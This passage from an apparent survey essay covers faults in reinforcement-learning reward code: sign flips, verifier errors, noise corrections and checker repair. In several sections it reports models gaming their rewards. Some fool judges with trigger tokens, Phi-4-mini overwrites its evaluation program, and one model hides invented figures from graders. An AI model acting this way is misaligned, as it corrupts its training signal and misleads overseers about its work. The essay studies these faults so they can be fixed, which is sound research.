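This situation is not new. In 1979 Boehm collected remarks from 50 student papers on recent software projects in the Los Angeles area. One student reported that the project's only major document was a "so-called specification" written after the program was complete, and that it looked more like a user's manual. By Turner's criterion, this was probably a description of the program, so checking the program against it would have proved very little.

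The objection does limit verification, which needs something to check against. It is weaker against the author's test, because people can have a definite rule in mind without writing it down. A programmer who types `wrong` where they meant `right` has made a mistake whether or not a design document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the computer scientist Peter Naur went further, holding that the developers' shared understanding of a program matters more than its documentation or specifications, because that understanding lets them modify the program sensibly.

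Unwritten rules have drawbacks. Boehm complained about the indispensable programmer who keeps the critical decisions in their head and documents nothing. When that person leaves, nobody can apply the test. The rules also change. Boehm cites an IBM software group whose projects' requirements changed by 25 percent on average during development, so the author's view may have changed since the code was written. If a team copied its checker from a library whose author never heard of the project, the person to ask is whoever decided what the reward should measure.

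Sometimes nobody has decided what the reward code should do in a particular case. Whoever wrote a mathematics checker may never have considered whether 2/4 should count as 1/2. When asked, they decide for the first time and have no earlier rule to keep or abandon, so the test can't classify the fault, and forcing an answer would be misleading. The same applies if nobody at Anthropic had settled whether graders should see Claude Opus 4's reasoning. These cases are better described as gaps in the specification, and they are common enough that a scheme with only "bug" and "bad objective" would misclassify many real faults.

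### A cause or a place

The other categories describe where something went wrong. An objective failure lies in what the system was told to pursue, and a channel failure lies in the delivery. "Bug" describes how it went wrong, through somebody's mistake. If so, a bug is not an alternative to an objective failure, because one failure can be both, just as a car accident can be both caused by ice and on the motorway.

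This objection has a lot of merit. Slips and decisions both occur at several stages of the reward computation. The sign flip was a slip in the arithmetic after the raw score, and the exposure of Claude's reasoning to graders was a slip in the inputs. A team could also decide to show its graders the reasoning, and the scores would be the same as if it had done so by accident.

Software engineers do not try to fit all this into one list. Avižienis and colleagues classify every fault from eight viewpoints at once, such as whether it arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether somebody introduced it deliberately. Eight two-way choices would allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. They describe an unchecked memory buffer, for example, as a developmental, internal, human-made, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent software fault.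 The same string of adjectives fits the sign flip. (They count later modifications of a system as development, so the refactor qualifies.)

A defender of the separate category can answer that a bug is also defined by where it occurs. In the levels that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a bug arises between the specification and the program, while a bad objective arises between the intention and the specification. This distinction works for the sign flip but not for the typing mistake in the design document, which has the cause of a bug but occurs where a bad objective would. Recording both the cause and the place is more accurate, because one doesn't always predict the other.

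The pseudonymous user Anirandis started a 2020 forum debate about sign flips by quoting OpenAI's account of the incident and asking whether such a bug in a far more capable system could lead to something worse than human extinction. One participant called the flip an ordinary bug that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented. On this view, dealing with flipped signs doesn't require solving the alignment problem a second time.

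Another participant, who had accidentally reversed an objective many times, thought the risk depended on the kind of AI system. One that starts with no knowledge and trains on the negative of its intended objective would most likely fail to learn at all, and the participant put the chance of it killing everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. A system that already knew a great deal about the world before being given a programmed goal might be vulnerable to a flipped sign, but the participant doubted that advanced AI would work this way. If it did, the main worry would be people's inability to specify the goal, with the sign flip as "a special case".

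These two positions are compatible because the first is about what causes the flip and how to prevent it, while the second is about the danger it shares with other wrong goals. The faulty GPT-2 does not fit neatly into either of the second participant's scenarios. It already wrote fluent English when training on the reversed reward began, so it did not fail to learn, but it acquired the bad behaviour through training rather than from a goal that someone inserted.

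People in the debate also disagreed about how far care can be relied on in practice. One reply predicted that sign flips would happen again, though without a large effect on the world. In a related discussion, a commenter pointed out that organisations with careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks still have disasters, because every safeguard fails some of the time. A bug that someone would catch by reading the code for an hour can still be missed because nobody does the reading.

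### Whether the category does any work

Reversing the reward on purpose would have produced the same model as OpenAI's bug did. If a model learns the same thing whether or not its reward was a mistake, a researcher who wants to predict or prevent dangerous behaviour might reasonably ignore the distinction.

Classifying failures can help people decide how to investigate and correct them, as well as predict behaviour. A patient may swallow the same wrong pill because the doctor prescribed it or because the pharmacist misfilled a correct prescription. A wrong prescription calls for a new decision about treatment, while a pharmacist's error calls for comparing the bottle with the prescription. Similarly, comparing a program with its formula would expose a reversed sign but not the fault in the boat race, which was in the formula itself.

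Responsibility also depends on the category. De Haas and Houkes observe that treating every software failure not caused by hardware as a design error gives software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts. Avižienis and colleagues divide both mistakes and bad decisions into accidents and incompetence, and expect that a serious case may need a board of inquiry or a court to decide which it was. Investigators of a harmful model would want to know whether a programmer had departed from a sound specification or faithfully implemented a poor one.

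Knowing that a fault is a bug may also help a little in predicting behaviour. Designers choose rewards that look sensible to them, so a chosen proxy will usually agree with the true reward over ordinary behaviour, as points in a boat race presumably do for human players. Nobody chooses a typing mistake, so it can produce a reward that no designer would want, including the exact reverse of the intended one. A reward that is negatively correlated with the intended one is therefore more likely to come from a slip than from a decision. This is only a tendency, and it does not help with subtler faults. The tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has the same effect on a model whether its author overlooked whole numbers or decided that they did not matter.

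## Finding and repairing faults in reward code

Each way of classifying a bug suggests a different repair. If a bug changes the objective, the team should rethink what it rewards. If it corrupts the reward signal, the team can estimate how often the reward is wrong and adjust for that. If it is a mismatch between code and specification, the team should test the code and fix it. Researchers have tried versions of all three, mostly with verifiers for mathematics and programming.

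### Adjusting the update for known error rates

The correction described earlier subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed reward and divides by J. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, so J is 0.6. An accepted answer's reward becomes 1.5 and a rejected answer's becomes −0.17. In a group of four answers with two accepted, subtracting the mean then gives +0.83 and −0.83 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. On average, the larger values make up for the signal that the errors removed.

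In ordinary GRPO this correction does nothing, because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both sets of values into +1 and −1. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore has two versions. One skips the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The other divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, calculated by subtracting the extra variance that the verifier's errors add.

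To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and made wrong answers by changing numbers in right ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of the right ones. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on its outputs gave 52.5 percent accuracy without the correction and 59.2 percent with it, the largest gain with a real reward model. On programming problems, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

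There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, with one pair of error rates and no divisor, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. Egashira and colleagues describe the similar correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate, so a team might get part of the benefit by adjusting the learning rate. Second, the researchers also trained a model with the corrected reward and the ordinary divisor, which by their theory should match training with no correction. With one reward model, that model scored 72.8 percent, against 76.5 percent without correction. Chance probably explains most of this 3.7-point difference, so it might also explain the full correction's 2.7-point gain in the same setting.

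Cai and colleagues' second correction uses only the false-negative rate, and estimating it required rechecking only about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the answer's format, training reached 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. This is good evidence for the channel view, because real parsers make such errors. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

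The correction failed when the answer keys were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced half of the keys with wrong answers the model had produced. Even when given the true error rates, the correction did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. The correction and the four other algorithms they tried all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

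Looking at a single question explains the failure. Suppose the right answer is 24, the key is 48, and the model often answers 48. The verifier rejects every right answer to this question and accepts a common wrong one, so J is negative. For a question with a correct key, J is 1. The average over all questions can still be positive, and a correction based on that average scores accepted answers above rejected ones on every question, so it changes the size of the bad update but not its direction. The model also repeated its own mistakes easily. When all the keys were wrong in this way, its average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct keys.

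Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger. For verifiers that accept too many wrong answers, Xu and colleagues instead propose in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* to learn only from rejections, which are often more reliable. How much a model can learn this way depends on how many wrong answers the verifier catches. Public tests caught 82 to 91 percent of wrong programs, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong ones.

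### Repairing the checker

A team with a second verifier can use it to replace wrong scores instead of estimating how many there are. In TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Xu and colleagues measured the gain mentioned earlier, 2.6 points on average, with Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 2.8 points, and each training step took about 6 percent longer.

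Most of the first model's gain came from one test of 250 problems, which the team chose because their answers are hard to check. The model's score on that test rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent, while its scores on the other three tests changed by at most 1.2 points. The team also picked training questions on which the rule-based checker was known to reject right answers, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less. The second check can only turn a 0 into a 1, so it cannot remove a false positive and may add some. Gupta and Joshi note that the second check's false-positive rate is unreported.

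A much more accurate verifier may improve training very little. *xVerify* (2025) presents a family of trained verifiers, the smallest of which beat every other method tested except GPT-4o. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward. One likely reason is that models adapt to a weak checker. Models trained with Math-Verify learned to put their answers in a box, a format Math-Verify can read. A parsing fault that rejects many right answers on a fixed test may therefore reject far fewer once the model learns the accepted format.

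Repairing a checker that a model has learned to fool is harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that approved wrong answers containing certain tokens. Training the judge further on those tokens cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen before. But when they searched again, they found new tokens that made the repaired judges accept 8.75 to 31 percent of wrong answers.

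Sometimes the main problem is what the reward measures rather than the checker. In another study that Gupta and Joshi survey, judges scored medical answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not really meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The rubric was a poor measure of quality, so the remedy is to rethink what the reward should measure, as the objective view suggests.

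### Repairing tests and answer keys

Thin test suites are a more ordinary fault to repair, and a few of them can cause much of the trouble. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the model before training and measured what share of those that passed the original tests (about three per task) failed a larger set of about 105. This share predicted quite well which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match).

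About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks. Zhang calculated this share from the training records but did not repair the 18 test suites and retrain, so we don't know how repairing them would affect a model. Some of the faults are also in the larger test set, which wrongly rejects some programs.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Zhang trained models on the larger set of tests in place of the original, leaky ones. The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the larger set, but training on the larger set improved accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The models were small and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer runs.

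Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. In tests of models that use software tools, stronger grader protection cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate.

Repairing answer keys takes more human work, but it can make the trained models more accurate. Zhu and Kang corrected a sample of 600 items from a Text2SQL dataset, with one researcher proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models trained on the corrected items were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. When Zhu and Kang instead trained on the original items using Cai and colleagues' correction, which treats the faults as noise, the models were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected items.

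Language models can do part of the checking. Zhu and Kang used them to find correct answers that had ended up in a set of deliberately wrong labels. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using Math-Verify, and asked GPT-5 to judge the ones that did not match. After they refined the judge's instructions, a sample of 100 verdicts contained no errors, which puts the true error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A similar procedure could find wrong or incomplete entries in an answer key. Zhu and Kang call verifier errors "often fixable engineering issues" and regard wrong annotations as the more persistent problem.

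### Catching a fault before or during a run

The table lists four detection methods and whether each would have caught three of the faults described earlier: the 2019 sign flip, the tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000, and the error that let graders read Claude's reasoning.

| Method | Sign flip | Tolerance fault | Exposed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests before the run | Yes, if they read the final reward | Only with a key of 10,000 or more | Only if they vary the reasoning alone |
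| A trusted score logged beside the reward | Yes | Possibly, but the gap may be tiny | Probably not |
| Reading samples | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, if they show what the grader received |
| Labellers who can stop the run | Yes, if they see new output | No | No |

In a *known-answer test*, the team runs the reward code on responses whose correct rewards it already knows. Testing one cheerful and one explicit continuation would have exposed the sign flip, but only if the test checked the reward that reached the learning algorithm, because the reward model's own scores were still right. OpenAI wrote that a bug in any component would break its whole system and that debugging one component in isolation was awkward, which is a good reason to test the entire reward calculation.

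For the tolerance fault, the choice of examples matters more. A hundred tests with small reference answers would all pass. Xin's audit found the fault because some of its reference answers were large. To detect exposed reasoning, a team could check whether any reasoning appears in the text that the grader receives. This would be more reliable than submitting the same answer with two different chains of thought and comparing the rewards, because a grading model may give slightly different scores even to identical inputs.

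Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers log an "oracle reward", a score from a checker they trust more, alongside the training reward. If the oracle reward falls while the training reward rises, something is badly wrong. The sign flip would have produced this pattern. A gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to exploit a fault. In one logic task, the two scores began to separate at about step 250. A gap that is constant from the start, as in Zhang's experiments, points to faulty tests that the model is not learning to exploit.

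Small faults are easy to miss in an average. If a sixth of the keys are 10,000 or more, and the model is off by exactly one on 3 percent of those questions, the tolerance fault raises the training reward by only half a percentage point. Exposed reasoning might not show up in the average at all, since OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on its graders' scores in its incident. The trusted checker can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to produce outputs that fooled both the judge used in training and the supposedly better judge used to evaluate them.

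Anyone who read a few outputs during the 2019 run would have seen the problem, but the researchers were asleep. OpenAI proposed letting any labeller stop a run, and compared this to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they see a defect. This is a sensible safeguard against faults that a person would easily notice but the program can't detect. It is less useful for training with automatic verifiers, which may involve no labellers. It also would not help with exposed reasoning, because labellers who see only a model's answers cannot tell what text a grader received.

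The mechanism also depends on how quickly people see new output. OpenAI usually waited about 30 minutes for labels to come back, and often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. It recommended collecting labels in large batches and training between them, which would also give researchers a natural time to look at the model's output. An automatic version of the cord could stop a run whenever a trusted score fell for several steps in a row, and would work while everyone was asleep.

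### What remains after the fix

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier could rescue training with a faulty one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, models that would have plateaued still reached good accuracy, only later. With a fault that caused collapse, this slowed the decline only slightly, and preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier on every second step.

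Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that triggered the fault. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Once every answer contains the trigger, the model has no incentive to drop it, because the steps with the faulty verifier provide no learning signal and the perfect verifier rewards right answers with or without it.

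The habit of opening with "Certainly" can also persist after a team fully fixes the bug. The corrected reward gives a right answer the same score with or without that opening, so it doesn't discourage the habit. A KL penalty might slowly weaken it, because the penalty favours text that the original model would have written. If the habit is harmless, the team may not care.

A model whose training has collapsed may be unable to recover even after the reward code is corrected, because it would almost never give an answer that earns the reward. After training with the "python" fault, Qwen answered only 0.6 percent of the sums correctly. If its chance of success were the same on every question, a group of four answers would contain a correct one about 2.4 percent of the time, so Qwen would learn from only one or two of the 64 questions in a training step. Before training, when it answered 20.6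 percent correctly, it would have learned from about 38.

Letting the grader see a model's reasoning could have a less visible lasting effect. If the penalty taught the model not to admit inventing a figure, as in the earlier spreadsheet example, hiding the reasoning from the grader would remove the pressure to conceal but would not make the model candid again. The reward code would now be correct, but the fault that began there would have become a failure in the learned goal, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

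The surest remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before the fault and retrain it. OpenAI considered this easy in 2019 because each run used little data, as human labels were expensive. Retraining costs much more for a large model that has trained for months.

Intervening during training seems to work better than correcting the finished model. Gupta and Joshi studied Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite the program that evaluated it and did so in 99.9 percent of its attempts. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied this behaviour. When, during training, they reduced the advantage of answers that showed the pattern, the rate fell to 24.9 percent. When they suppressed the pattern only while the trained model was writing its answers, the rate was still 72.3 percent.

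Cheating can also spread to other models through training data. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained six models on sample solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the sample solutions by true reward, rather than by the reward from the faulty tests, removed the inherited cheating. A team that fixes its reward code should therefore also check any data its earlier models produced while the bug was active.
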